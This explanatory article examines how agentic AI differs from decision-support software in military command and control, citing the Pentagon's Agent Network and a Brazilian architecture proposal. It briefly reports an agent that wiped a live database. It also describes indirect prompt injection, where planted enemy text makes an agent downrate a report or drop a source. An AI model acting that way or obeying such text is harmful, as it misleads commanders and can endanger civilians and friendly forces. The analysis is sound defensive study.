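# Agentic AI in military operations and how its role differs from decision support

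## Command, staff work and military software

Agentic AI in military operations refers to AI systems that help plan and direct armed forces by pursuing an assigned goal over several steps, without a person specifying each one. Armed forces have used software for planning and command for decades, mostly as decision support, which sorts, retrieves, analyses or displays information and leaves the next step to a person. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites Agent Network, which the United States Department of War launched in June 2026, as an example of agentic AI. Its stated purpose is to have AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The paper's source is the department's own announcement.

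Headquarters that adopt decision-support software or AI agents already have people doing the sorting, checking and scheduling. It is hard to judge what an agent changes without knowing what those people do.

### Command and control

Command and control (C2) is a commander's exercise of authority over forces to accomplish a mission. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) describes it as the way the US Department of Defense makes operational decisions, and divides it into five questions: who commands, which forces, when, where and how. Software has traditionally belonged under "how", which covers the hardware and systems that bring data to commanders and transmit their orders. Much of the worry about agents is that software could also become part of the "who" and begin to exercise command without anyone having decided that it should.

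In *Understanding Command and Control*, Alberts and Hayes (2006) use a thermostat to distinguish command from control. Command is a statement of the desired outcome, such as the temperature someone picks for a room. The thermostat then exercises control by comparing the sensor's reading with the target and switching the heater or air conditioner on or off. This sort of control is easy to automate because it amounts to a simple decision tied to scripted behaviour.

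The example gets harder when the aim is comfort instead of a temperature, because comfort varies from person to person, depends on humidity, light and clothing, and has no generally accepted sensor. Someone has to work out what the aim means before any adjusting can start. Military intent is much more like comfort than like a temperature. It covers the purpose of an operation and the result the commander wants, and Alberts and Hayes argue that it means little without a position on how much risk is acceptable.

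Command also includes assigning roles and resources and setting constraints, such as rules of engagement, which specify when and how units may use force. Control means checking whether the effort is on track and adjusting it within those constraints. Alberts and Hayes count a change to roles or resources during an operation as control, but a change to the intent as command.

Official sources use "control" less consistently. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025), "control" means an authority that a commander holds, while directing aircraft from an airborne radar plane is called battle management. *Command and Control Terms of Reference*, an article on the Air University website, describes control as communication that conveys the commander's decisions and intent. The Alberts and Hayes definition is the most useful for thinking about software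 because it describes work without specifying who or what performs it. Richard and colleagues value the distinction for much the same reason, since it marks a boundary that an evaluator can look for inside a system with delegated authority.

### From a report to an action

In a hypothetical case, an airborne radar detects a line of vehicles moving at night towards a river crossing. The radar was pointed at that road only because somebody in a headquarters had already ranked it above other roads.

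The report reaches an intelligence analyst, who compares it with photographs, intercepted signals and the previous night's reports to judge whether it describes military vehicles or fleeing civilians, and whether the movement is new or the same supply run as yesterday. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control* uses the word "understanding" only for the end product of this work, a complete mental image of the situation that people form by combining what they know and filling the gaps with judgment and intuition. The analyst can also decide that the report is not worth passing on, in which case the commander never hears of it.

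If the report goes forward, planners develop options for the commander, called courses of action. These might be to keep watching, block the crossing or strike the column. A legal adviser examines whether the law and the rules of engagement allow each one. Operations staff look for friendly troops nearby and check that the aircraft and ammunition are available. The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves one option. The headquarters issues orders and units act on them. Afterwards, other staff assess the result, and their assessment changes what the headquarters looks for next.

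Military staffs run this sequence on a timetable. A clear example is the US military's joint air tasking cycle, which turns a commander's guidance into a day's flying. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes its stages as follows.

| Stage | Hours before flying begins | What the staff produce |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72–60 | A directive that refines guidance from higher headquarters |
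| Target development and nomination | 60–36 | A single list of targets in order of priority |
| Matching weapons and aircraft to targets | 48–18 | A master attack plan |
| Production of orders | 18–12 | The air tasking order, with refuelling, callsigns and radio frequencies |
| Execution | 0, for 24 hours | The sorties themselves |
| Assessment | During and after | Damage assessments that feed the next target list |

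People do all the filtering, checking and pacing in that table. Different commands nominate targets, and a staff ranks them. Because aircraft are limited, a low-ranked target may not be struck that day. The matching stage is a check, since a plan that lacks tankers or a suitable weapon goes back for revision.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco trace the 72-hour planning cycle to the Vietnam War and note that joint doctrine from 2018 and an Air Force manual from 2024 reaffirm it. They attribute its persistence to the complexity of the planning and the limits of existing tools. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of them saw General Tommy Franks grow frustrated at waiting three or four days to hit a couple of dozen known targets that had suddenly become urgent. A faster process exists for unforeseen targets, but commanders reserve only a few aircraft for it.

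The U.S. Air Force uses the term "battle rhythm" for its schedule of boards, cells and working groups. The schedule puts decision cycles that run at different speeds onto one timetable, so the commander receives critical information at set decision points. Whoever draws it up would not normally be described as deciding the questions on it, but they influence when those questions are answered.

The human process has flaws too. Staffs have done much of the target coordination in spreadsheets and slides, with different commands holding different versions, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that the resulting errors risk civilian harm or strikes on friendly forces. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer call the whole staff system, which rests on a 200-year-old Napoleonic model, too slow for modern war. Their argument warrants some caution because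 Strohmeyer works on agentic warfare at the company Scale AI and the Pentagon's AI office funded the report. However, the slowness is not really in dispute. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2022 that US defence officials had also complained about a "multiday process".

### Boyd's loop

The best-known model of military decision-making is the OODA loop, developed by John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. A fighter observes, orients, decides and acts, then observes the results and repeats the cycle. Orienting means using experience and context to interpret what one has observed. It also affects the other steps, since people's existing beliefs influence what they notice. The side that completes the loop faster gains an advantage, because its opponent keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. This is why militaries are interested in operational tempo, the rate at which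 a force completes these cycles.

Boyd defined the OODA loop only loosely. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, a post on the website Slightly East of New, he was using the phrase "operating inside the OODA loop" by the mid-1970s but had not written down what the loop was. In 1989 he still described it as four steps in a line, and he did not need a sketch of it until his last briefing, in the early 1990s. Others have made their own versions. The U.S. Air Force teaches commanders to understand, visualise, decide and direct. NATO's version has collecting, decision-making and effecting, arranged around a function that connects them.

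These models all follow a single decision-maker through a cycle, which limits their use for this subject. Richard and colleagues make this criticism of both Boyd's loop and the NATO cycle, which they say omit the limits of each participant's authority, the dealings between higher and lower headquarters, and the flow of information among them. In the river crossing example, one headquarters observes the vehicles, a second interprets the report, a third has the authority to approve a strike, and an air unit hundreds of kilometres away acts. Boyd's loop has no place for software that sits between the first headquarters and the second, although that software might determine whether the third ever faces a decision.

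### Who decides, who talks to whom, who knows what

Alberts and Hayes offer a description that does have room for it. Working with specialists from NATO and other nations, they concluded that three things distinguish one way of running C2 from another:

- the allocation of decision rights, or who decides what;
- the patterns of interaction, or who exchanges information with whom;
- the distribution of information, or who knows what.

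Alberts and Hayes define a decision right as belonging to the people or organisations whom others accept as the authority on a particular kind of choice in particular circumstances. That acceptance may rest on law, regulation, practice, role, merit or force of personality. They define the term broadly because they care much more about where an organisation actually operates than where its charts place it, and its effective decision rights can differ from its formal ones.

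Under the doctrine of most modern forces, an officer caught in an ambush does not consult higher headquarters before departing from the plan. He acts, then reports what he has done and asks for support. If his actions took him outside the existing guidance, the distribution of decision rights has changed without formal approval. A more routine example is the practice of issuing orders in the commanding officer's name even when a logistics specialist made the choice.

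The three dimensions depend on one another. Alberts and Hayes treat decision rights as the most fundamental, since they shape who talks to whom, and the two together largely determine who knows what. Influence can also run the other way. The analyst who discarded the report about the vehicles had no right to decide on a strike, but settled the matter that night by controlling what the commander knew.

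Alberts and Hayes wrote about "individuals or organizations", with networked human forces in mind, and favoured spreading decision rights more widely. Richard and colleagues applied the three dimensions to AI agents. They judge that an agent can shift all three at once, often without any explicit decision by the organisation. They reasoned from how agents work and ran no trials. The framework does provide a way to describe such a shift without first settling whether doctrine permits it.

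### Decision-support tools and agents

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list six functions of AI-enabled decision-support systems. These systems take in many kinds of data, generate information suited to each user's job, let users build their own displays, automate some of the steps that carry out a decision, share a common body of knowledge, and pass data directly to other military systems so that nobody has to retype it. Their main example is Maven Smart System, which the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps adopted for targeting. They report that 20 people using it in 2022 did work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it spans two settings nineteen years apart and was not a controlled trial.

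One proposal to extend Maven to ammunition supply would keep the software in a conventional decision-support role. Planners today gather stock reports from artillery units, work out what each will need and write the order by hand. The extended Maven, which does not yet exist in this form, would keep a draft order up to date as units fired and plans changed. However sophisticated the forecasting, the draft would remain available for review until the appropriate commander chose to send it.

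An agent is built differently from a decision-support system. Richard and colleagues describe a generic design drawn from the technical and policy literature, and they do not claim that fielded military systems follow it. The central component is a *model*, the trained AI system that interprets text or images and selects what to do next. A model alone only turns an input into an output, so engineers build a *control loop*, also called an orchestrator, around it to break the task into parts and call the model repeatedly. *Tools* are the functions the model can invoke, such as a database query, a request to a sensor or a message to another C2 system. *Memory* holds the working context of the current session and, in many designs, information from earlier ones, so that an officer coming on shift can use what the system stored during the previous officer's shift. An interface lets a person set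 the goal, see the recommendations and override them.

An officer might, for example, give the agent the goal of tracking movement at every river crossing in the sector. The control loop sends the goal and the relevant memory to the model, which selects a tool and perhaps requests last night's radar reports. The loop stores the result in memory and calls the model again with the new information. The model may then request a photograph of one crossing but not of the other five. This second request follows from the first result without anyone having specified it. The cycle continues until the agent meets its goal, reaches a limit or receives an order to stop.

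Some agents also delegate work to other agents. In one of Richard and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, a planning agent receives a campaign objective and divides it among sub-agents: one models supply, another strike options, and a third the intelligence the plan would require. The planning agent combines their answers into courses of action and revises these as the situation changes, without waiting for an instruction. The agents do a fair share of a planning staff's work, including the exchanges between specialists that officers used to handle.

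A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot take a given step until that person consents. Maven, for example, transfers target information and fire orders to artillery once a human approves. A human is *on the loop* when the system takes the step on its own while a person watches and can stop it. The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems of the 1980s could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators had activated that mode. An operator who then monitors the engagements, ready to override the system, is on the loop.

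Both phrases describe a person's position at one step, but people often apply them to a whole system, which causes confusion. An officer can be in the loop for the order to strike the vehicles at the crossing while no one supervises the software that ranked the night's reports and put the one about those vehicles at the top.

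## What separates an agent from a decision-support tool

Even if a person must approve each strike, a system could do anywhere from a little to most of the other work in a headquarters. Automation researchers and AI researchers have both drawn up lists that describe a system's share of the work more exactly than an approval rule does.

### Four functions, and why they are not enough

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work people can hand to a machine into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. Richard and colleagues cite this as the division that research on human-machine teaming uses. In the river-crossing case, a system acquires information when it points the radar at a road, analyses it when it compares the vehicles with the previous night's supply run, selects an action when it recommends that the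 force block the crossing, and implements the action when it transmits the order.

The scheme is useful because a headquarters can automate one function heavily and leave the next to people. An assurance that "a human decides" covers only the third function, and the first two may already be fully automated.

Simpler machines can also perform all four functions, so the functions alone do not separate agents from them. A thermostat does everything from sensing the temperature to operating the switch, and an air defence system also performs all four when operators have set it to engage incoming missiles automatically. Nobody would call the thermostat an agent in the modern sense, because an engineer specified each of its responses beforehand. The four functions show how much of a job a machine does, but not whether the machine or a person worked out how to do it.

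### Marks and properties of agency

Wooldridge and Jennings proposed four marks of agency in 1995, which Richard and colleagues adopt and update with later work:

- *autonomy*, meaning that the system operates without direct human intervention and controls its own actions and internal state;
- *reactivity*, meaning that it perceives its environment and responds to changes, including ones that nobody anticipated;
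- *pro-activeness*, meaning that it takes the initiative in pursuing an objective, which an operator supplies without specifying the method;
- *social ability*, meaning that it communicates with people and other systems and can allocate tasks to further copies of itself.

The thermostat has some autonomy and limited reactivity but no pro-activeness, so it will never look for the open window that keeps the room cold. Of the four marks, pro-activeness best distinguishes agents from ordinary automation. Basic social ability is less distinctive because military systems have exchanged formatted messages for decades.

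Richard and colleagues turn these rather abstract marks into seven properties that an evaluator could look for in a system. The examples in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

| Property | What it means | Example at the river crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent memory | The system keeps information across sessions and changes of operator | It treats tonight's column as routine because an earlier shift marked a similar one as a supply run |
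| Objective flexibility | It adjusts its priorities as circumstances change, without an instruction | It stops watching every crossing equally and concentrates on one |
| Expanding integration | It comes to use more platforms, databases and tools after certification | It begins to use an allied drone feed that was absent from its tests |
| Open-ended action space | It produces actions that designers could not list in advance | It asks a neighbouring unit for a patrol report |
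| Proactive information seeking | It determines which sources to query | It requests photographs of one crossing and none of the others |
| Accumulated non-determinism | Small variations at one step feed into later steps, so the same start can lead to different ends | One run ends with advice to keep watching, another with advice to strike |
| Multi-agent coordination and delegation | It gives parts of the task to other agents, often in ordinary language | It has a second agent judge whether the vehicles are military |

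Richard and colleagues assembled this list to find out where existing test methods would have trouble, so it includes properties that are not reasons to buy an agent, such as accumulated non-determinism. The list is still more practical than the four marks, because most of its entries describe something an engineer could find in the software or its records.

### Three questions about what the staff no longer do

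A commander who is considering such a system needs something shorter, tied to the work that staff officers do now. They filter reports, check the doubtful ones and control when the next stage begins. Three questions cover that work:

- Does the system choose what people see?
- Does it choose what people check?
- Does it start, hold or release a step without being asked?

In these questions, a system "chooses" only when it decides something that the user's request and any prewritten rules left open. The same condition applies to the third question, because without it a device as simple as a doorbell would qualify. The questions simplify the lists above, and none of those researchers proposed them in this form.

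The first question concerns the acquisition and analysis of information. Proactive information seeking and persistent memory both suggest that the answer is yes. The second concerns escalation, which means sending an item to a person for checking. A system with objective flexibility may change what it escalates from one hour to the next. The third question covers steps such as requesting a photograph or messaging another unit, as well as firing a weapon. Holding is easy to overlook, because an agent that waits for one more report before presenting an option has delayed a decision without producing anything a supervisor would notice.

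An assessment of whether a system acts or only supports decisions can become outdated as the system is integrated with more systems and its non-determinism accumulates. An agent that only read databases when the force bought it can initiate steps once somebody connects it to a messaging system.

The table below applies the questions to five systems, including the Pentagon's Agent Network and an architecture that Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) proposed for the Brazilian armed forces in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*.

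| System | Chooses what people see? | Chooses what people check? | Starts, holds or releases a step unasked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Barely; the user sets the terms and a fixed rule sets the order | No | No |
| Fixed-threshold alarm | No | No; a person set the limit | One preset step |
| Chatbot that summarises on request | Within the material that the user supplies | Only indirectly, through what it omits | No |
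| Brazilian proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes for queries, alerts and subtasks; no for effects on weapons |
| Agent Network | Yes, on the official description | Probably | Yes for scanning and preparing options; beyond that, unknown |

### Search, alarm and chatbot

An officer who types "vehicles" and "crossing" into a search tool receives every report that contains both words, newest first. The officer chose the search terms, a programmer set the order, and the tool stops once it has displayed the list. If a report is missing from the list, the officer can open it and check it for both words.

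An alarm that sounds whenever a ground sensor counts more than ten vehicles in an hour would count as an agent only on a loose reading of the questions. Nobody requests the alert when it sounds, and the alert determines which traffic a person examines. But a person chose the threshold of ten, and the alarm applies it to every count until somebody changes the setting.

Scale AI, where Strohmeyer works, is developing a more ambitious system. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) describe "agentic alerting," in which a crude sensor detects an anomaly and the software tasks a more precise sensor to investigate. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and it does not establish whether the product is an agent. If engineers simply linked the second sensor to the first, the system is a two-stage alarm. If a model selects the second sensor and judges whether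 the result deserves anyone's attention, the answers to all three questions change.

The chatbot is harder to classify. An officer might give it forty patrol reports and ask for a one-page summary. The officer selects the material and starts the task, and the chatbot stops when it has produced the page. Braga and colleagues call language models used this way "passive" because they cannot plan, use tools or carry out several steps. They date the shift away from this design to around 2022.

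Yet the chatbot selected what to leave out. No preset rule required it to mention the vehicles at the crossing and omit a broken generator. The officer could still read all forty reports, but had asked for a summary to avoid doing so.

### Does every ranking already decide what matters?

The chatbot's omissions raise an objection to distinguishing tools that display information from agents that choose. Any ranking affects what a reader who is short of time will see. If a search tool lists the newest reports first, an officer who reads only the first page will miss last week's reports further down. If displaying information always involves selecting it, the distinction seems false.

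The objection is right that no tool is neutral, which is why even the keyword search gets "barely" in the table instead of "no". But the officer knows that the search lists reports from newest to oldest and can reverse the order. The neglected report is still on page nine for anyone who looks. When an agent does not query a source, the report never enters the list, so the officer can't find it by looking further down. The agent may also draw on different sources in its next run. Richard and colleagues argue that an agent which selects its own sources acquires a decision right, because its selection determines what information is available when the command reasons about the situation.

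The objection is still partly right. Engineers can train a ranking program on past data instead of writing its rules by hand, and the result may be as hard to inspect as an agent, although it has no goal, tools or memory of earlier sessions. The first question would do little to distinguish such a program from an agent, and a commander would have good reason to worry about both. That question is useful for identifying a risk that agents share with some older software, but the third question is the better guide to whether a system is an agent.

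### Why agency is a matter of degree

Richard and colleagues treat agency as a continuum, and the mixed answers in the table fit that view. A system can show a high degree of agency on one question and none on another. It can also have more freedom in some tasks than in others, and its operators can change that freedom without replacing the software.

Army Cyber Command operates and defends the US Army's networks and attacks other networks. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, told a conference in October that his staff consider whether an agent should do a given task alone or whether a human should still check it, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). The command began in April with agents for a handful of jobs, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst, and has since mapped out agents for every role in a Cyber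 Protection Team. Staff watch how the agents perform, retrain them where necessary and gradually give them more freedom. Their decisions change daily and weekly.

Eubank also said that all of the work currently has a human in the loop. He described people checking the agents' output every day, which could be much looser oversight than requiring a person's consent before each step. His remarks were a commander's summary for an audience and do not make clear which he meant. Any statement about how agentic this workforce is would need to specify a date and a task.

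How much agency a system has is also separate from how skilled it is. A language model performs a limited number of operations for each token, the unit of text it processes. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites Vishal Sikka, a former executive of the software company SAP, who argues that when a task requires more computation than its tokens allow, nothing can prevent the model from producing false output. His argument concerns the language model. A control loop can pass a difficult calculation to a separate program, but something still has to recognise that the calculation is needed.

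Illia Pashkov, who founded SINT Labs and edits a publication about agents, gave Defense One a more favourable view. He said he had watched agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but he also mentioned a company whose agent had wiped a live database. Neither man was reporting a military trial. The database case is still a useful warning, because even an agent that is bad at its job can do such damage once it has permission to act.

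### The Brazilian proposal

Braga and colleagues, at Brazil's Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica, call their design a "decision-support layer". A central orchestrating agent receives a request from a commander or staff officer, breaks it into subtasks and delegates these to specialised agents, each of which can reach only certain tools and data. The design covers four kinds of work:

- decision support, such as estimating threats, recommending routes and ranking targets or tasks;
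- situational analysis, which includes comparing forces and monitoring changes;
- feasibility studies for purchases and other long-term planning;
- suggestions for countermeasures.

The design is clearly agentic on the first question. An agent combines radar detections, intercepted signals and intelligence reports to estimate how probable and severe a threat is. Agents rank targets by criteria the command has already defined, which limits their freedom, but an agent's own threat estimate could easily be one of the inputs to that ranking.

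The second answer is also "yes". The monitoring agent keeps a summary of the situation up to date and flags significant changes without being asked. Braga and colleagues give two examples, a new contact appearing and a change in an enemy unit's readiness. They set no numerical threshold for "significant", so the agent would have to judge at least partly for itself which changes qualify. They also want automatic checks on whether an agent has drifted from its authorised objective, with deviations sent to a person for review, so software would also help determine when people review an agent.

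The third answer depends on the step. Agents can query databases, raise alerts and assign subtasks. A recommendation that would affect operational or weapon systems must first pass a human-approval gate, where a named person has to consent. Braga and colleagues rule out autonomous offensive action. Even in cyber defence, where speed is a common argument for automation, their agents would only suggest isolating part of a network.

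They propose different permissions for different uses:

| Use | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Administrative | Query and combine non-sensitive data with considerable freedom, but produce only reports and analyses |
| Strategic | Use consolidated intelligence to produce analyses and scenarios |
| Operational | Correlate command data and propose courses of action, subject to the operational commander's approval |
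| Tactical | Receive sensor data, potentially in real time, but issue only alerts and suggestions |

One architecture therefore falls at several points on the continuum. The tactical restriction is weaker than it appears, because an agent limited to issuing alerts still influences what a busy crew checks.

An agent is called "decision support" largely because a person receives its recommendation and may reject it. The label describes this approval step accurately but is much less informative about how the agent produced the recommendation. Braga and colleagues address this by requiring every recommendation to include a justification traceable to the data sources the agent consulted. An officer could then check the evidence the agent used, but the trace would not show a relevant source that the agent never queried.

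The proposal is conceptual and has no prototype, so its approval gate is untested. Braga and colleagues suggest assessing a future version in a simulated joint exercise. They would measure how quickly it produces options, how many recommendations have a complete chain of evidence, how often people override it and how long approval takes.

### Agent Network

The Pentagon's project is much closer to use, but the public knows less about how it works. The main source is a June 2026 press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. In it, the Department of War promises that agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The stated aim is to shorten the time between identifying a critical development and acting on it.

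The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the project with US Pacific Command, Southern Command and European Command. According to the release, the contractor Palantir supplies the command-and-control work behind Maven Smart System, and a second contractor, Lumbra, supplies orchestration technology, which is software that coordinates agents. The department promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. It provides no test results, no baseline for "within seconds" and no example of an option the agents have produced.

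The assurance that has drawn the most attention is that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. If accurate, this rules out the most alarming possibility. But "autonomously" applies to selecting as well as striking, so the statement would still be true if an agent nominated a target and an officer approved it. In the joint air tasking cycle, staff do substantial work nominating and ranking targets long before anyone authorises a sortie. The release does not specify whether agents will do any of that work.

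Based on the department's own description, the answer to the first question is yes, because the systems that the agents scan hold far more than a commander could read, and the agents turn some of it into options. On the second, the agents would presumably separate critical developments from routine ones, although the department has not described a threshold or a procedure for escalation. On the third, the agents scan continuously, so they search and prepare options without a fresh request each time. It is unknown whether they can also task a sensor, send a draft to another headquarters or hold an option back.

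MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* dates the launch to 25 June and reports that the agents will recommend courses of action and speed up tasks that now require manual coordination between systems and teams. If the agents handle that coordination themselves, the third answer becomes a firmer "yes". MeriTalk also reports that the first uses will include "predictive targeting", a term it does not explain and that does not appear in the department's release. The CDAO's website describes plans to build a framework for agents first and the initial targeting agents within the first year, so the June launch was probably more the start of a programme than the delivery of a finished system.

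The project began with a strategy memorandum that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026) set up seven "pace-setting projects", including Agent Network. Its one-sentence charter was to develop and experiment with agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The January wording is broader than the June assurance. The department may have narrowed the project, or "execution" may always have meant work such as passing on orders that a person has approved, but the published documents do not show which.

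Hegseth required each project to hold a first demonstration with its intended users within six months. The launch came about two weeks before that deadline, although the press release does not mention a demonstration. He also ordered monthly reports that would include each project's deployment speed and how much it shortened operational cycles. The memorandum states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. It lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials should remove "blockers". This does not contradict the later promise of rigorous testing, but it indicates that the project's managers are under pressure to move quickly.

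In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (National Defense University), Annett and Giordano see the department's wider adoption of AI as a reconfiguration of decision-making authority. They are interpreting policy, not reporting observations of Agent Network in use.

There has been little news of Agent Network since June. Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* (2026), an August article from a promoter of defence industry events, mostly repeats the official account. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026), published in September, reports remarks about Maven by Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, that did not mention Agent Network. Soldier Systems Daily has since carried an announcement about a Department of War Super Intelligence Office, which supports Maven and is responsible for getting AI tools to soldiers. That office may be the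 CDAO under a new name, in which case Agent Network would presumably move with it, but this is an inference.

### Two labels without settled meanings

A sceptic could say that "agent" is a marketing term that doesn't deserve this much analysis, and there is plenty of evidence for that view. Williams reports in *Pentagon staff embracing vibe coding* that Pentagon personnel have created more than 100,000 AI agents with tools that require little programming. These agents run on unclassified networks and mostly handle administrative work. Together they average about 25,000 sessions a day, so if each session involves one agent, at least three-quarters of them go unused on a typical day. Some may do little more than run a stored request on a document, which would make them chatbots by the three questions.

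Scale AI's usage is even looser. Tadross and Jonker define "agentic warfare" as "deterrence by decisional advantage", a strategic result that a well-trained human staff might also achieve. Official vocabulary is also unsettled. MeriTalk reported in October that the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" in executive branch documents where it would previously have written "AI".

Researchers have not agreed on a definition either. Richard and colleagues group under autonomy what others describe as "independent execution", "directness of impact" or the degree of user supervision. Researchers also disagree about whether dealing with many stakeholders is a feature of the agent or of its surroundings. These accounts overlap considerably, but a manufacturer could satisfy one and fail another.

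The sceptic is right about the word, but the difference in behaviour remains, and a buyer can look for it in the system's logs. These would show which sources the system queried on its own initiative, which items it sent to a person and which it let pass, and which steps it started or delayed. If the logs contain no such actions, the buyer has acquired a conventional tool labelled as an agent.

Using the label "agent" loosely makes it harder to write good policy. A policy for "agents" that covers both a report-drafting assistant and a targeting agent is likely to be too strict for the first or too lax for the second. A Defense Department intelligence security official, who does not work on Agent Network, told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

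The term "decision support" has the same problem. In the narrow sense, a decision-support tool leaves the next step to a person, but many authors use the term more broadly. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list six functions, two of which involve acting on information as well as presenting it: automating steps that carry out a decision and passing data to other systems. One of Richard and colleagues' hypothetical "decision support" systems maintains a shared picture for a naval task group and queries ships, aircraft and submarines based on the gaps it identifies. Another tracks units across a theatre and proposes new assignments without being asked.

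In this broad usage, "decision support" describes the system's place in an organisation where a person formally makes the decision, while "agentic" describes how the system does its work. The same software can be both, as the Brazilian proposal is. An official may therefore be accurate in saying that a system only supports decisions, even if it selected the sources, discarded most of what it found and began preparing the options before any officer knew there was a decision to make.

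## Deciding what matters

An agent that monitors the river crossings has to condense several databases into a page for an officer. It does this in four steps and can lose the report about the vehicles at any of them.

The agent first picks sources, and might request radar tracks and drone video but no patrol reports. It then writes the queries. A query for "military vehicles" could miss a patrol's note about lorries driving without lights. The search tool returns a limited number of results, often ranked by similarity of meaning instead of shared words, and the agent discards most of them as irrelevant. It summarises the rest, and the summary can shorten "possible bridging equipment, seen once in poor light" to "bridging equipment" or omit it.

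A person's keyword search for "vehicles" and "crossing" will miss a report that mentions only lorries at a ford, which an agent would probably find. But an empty result from the keyword search means that no report in that database contains both words, and a colleague who doubts the terms can change them. When an agent reports nothing of interest, it has found nothing it judged relevant, in the places it looked, using queries it wrote for that task. An officer needs all of those details before treating the agent's report as evidence that the road was empty.

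### Source selection as a decision right

Richard and colleagues argue that source selection is a decision right, because a commander can weigh only the information that reaches the headquarters. Suppose patrol reports mention a column at a ford between two crossings, but the agent never queries those reports and presents two options, watching the northern crossing or the southern one. The commander can choose either, but has no reason to ask about the ford.

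Intelligence staffs have always had the power to select information for commanders. But a headquarters appoints its analysts, and a commander can ask them what they left out. A headquarters may give an AI agent the same power just by installing it.

The argument can be overstated, because commanders also get information from subordinate units by radio, from liaison officers and from their own visits to the front, and an agent controls none of these. How much protection these sources offer depends on how many people still read the raw reports, and Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, expect agents to reduce the number of support staff that senior officers need.

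Matei and Reed favour this kind of filtering, with good reason. They cite research on information overload which found that decisions improve with more information up to a point and then get worse. In their example, a battalion commander who would have received 40 updates about collapsed bridges gets one message, which reports trouble on the main supply route and recommends an alternate within four hours. That is plainly more useful to a tired officer, but the officer cannot tell from the message whether one of the 40 updates cast doubt on the alternate route.

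Their framework ties the filter to the commander's critical information requirements, a short list of the questions the commander considers most important. In one French design they describe, commanders and staff set three to five of these. Fixed rules raise alerts for simple matters such as bridge damage, while people and software work together on harder ones such as a change in the enemy's posture. This gives the commander back much of the decision about what is relevant, because a person has written the test for it. The list helps least against surprise, since an enemy will try to do something that nobody thought to put on it. Liikola and Blomvall (2025) also warn in *Beyond Linear Planning* that using AI mainly to reduce data could return planners to a mechanical view of war and leave them less able to adapt.

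### Two maritime cases

Richard and colleagues examine two problems with their hypothetical naval system, which queries ships, aircraft and submarines to fill the gaps it finds in a task group's shared picture.

How complete the picture is therefore depends on the system's own estimate of what is missing. Suppose it has good radar coverage of one sector and rates that sector as well understood. It does not query the acoustic sensors on friendly submarines, so an enemy submarine there never appears, and the sector looks like empty sea on the display. Asking the system how complete its picture is would not help, because the answer would come from the same estimate. A cruder rule that polled every platform once an hour might have found the submarine, but it would also have sent many useless queries.

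The other problem arises at the change of watch. The relieving officer inherits an up-to-date picture, but it mixes the system's inferences with observations and does not mark which is which. A contact might be labeled "fishing vessel" because an aircraft photographed its nets, or because the system noticed six hours ago that it was moving slowly. An officer would trust the photograph much more. A wrong label can also go uncorrected, because a sector that contains only a known fishing vessel does not look like a gap and prompts no further queries.

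Freezing the memory is a poor solution because, as Richard and colleagues point out, it would sacrifice the continuity between watches that the system exists to provide. A headquarters also cannot count on officers to be suspicious of what they inherit. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight.

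### Hostile text in retrieved documents

Some of what an agent retrieves comes from the enemy, including intercepted messages, captured documents and public posts. Staffs have always had to consider whether such material is false. An agent adds another danger because a language model receives its task, its memory and retrieved documents together as text, with no reliable boundary between the instructions and the material they apply to. Richard and colleagues cite research on *indirect prompt injection*, in which a model treats text planted in a document as a command.

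The planted text could do harm simply by making the agent rate a report as unimportant or stop consulting a source, and the omission would look like any other. Checking the format of incoming documents offers little protection, because hostile text can be well formed. Restricting the agent's tools limits the damage elsewhere, but an agent that can only summarise can still leave something out.

### Errors in AI summaries

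Models also omit and distort information without an adversary's help. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where experts can compare a summary with the full record. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI summaries of patient charts, in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations, meaning statements that the record did not support. The rates were much closer in another evaluation it cites, of GPT-4 summaries from an emergency department, where 47% of summaries had omissions and 42% had hallucinations.

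Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 hospital admissions. Their software proposed ten important sentences that seemed to be missing from each summary, and two clinicians judged them independently. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten sentences per summary as real omissions. The sample is small, and the average would have been the same or lower if both clinicians had to agree.

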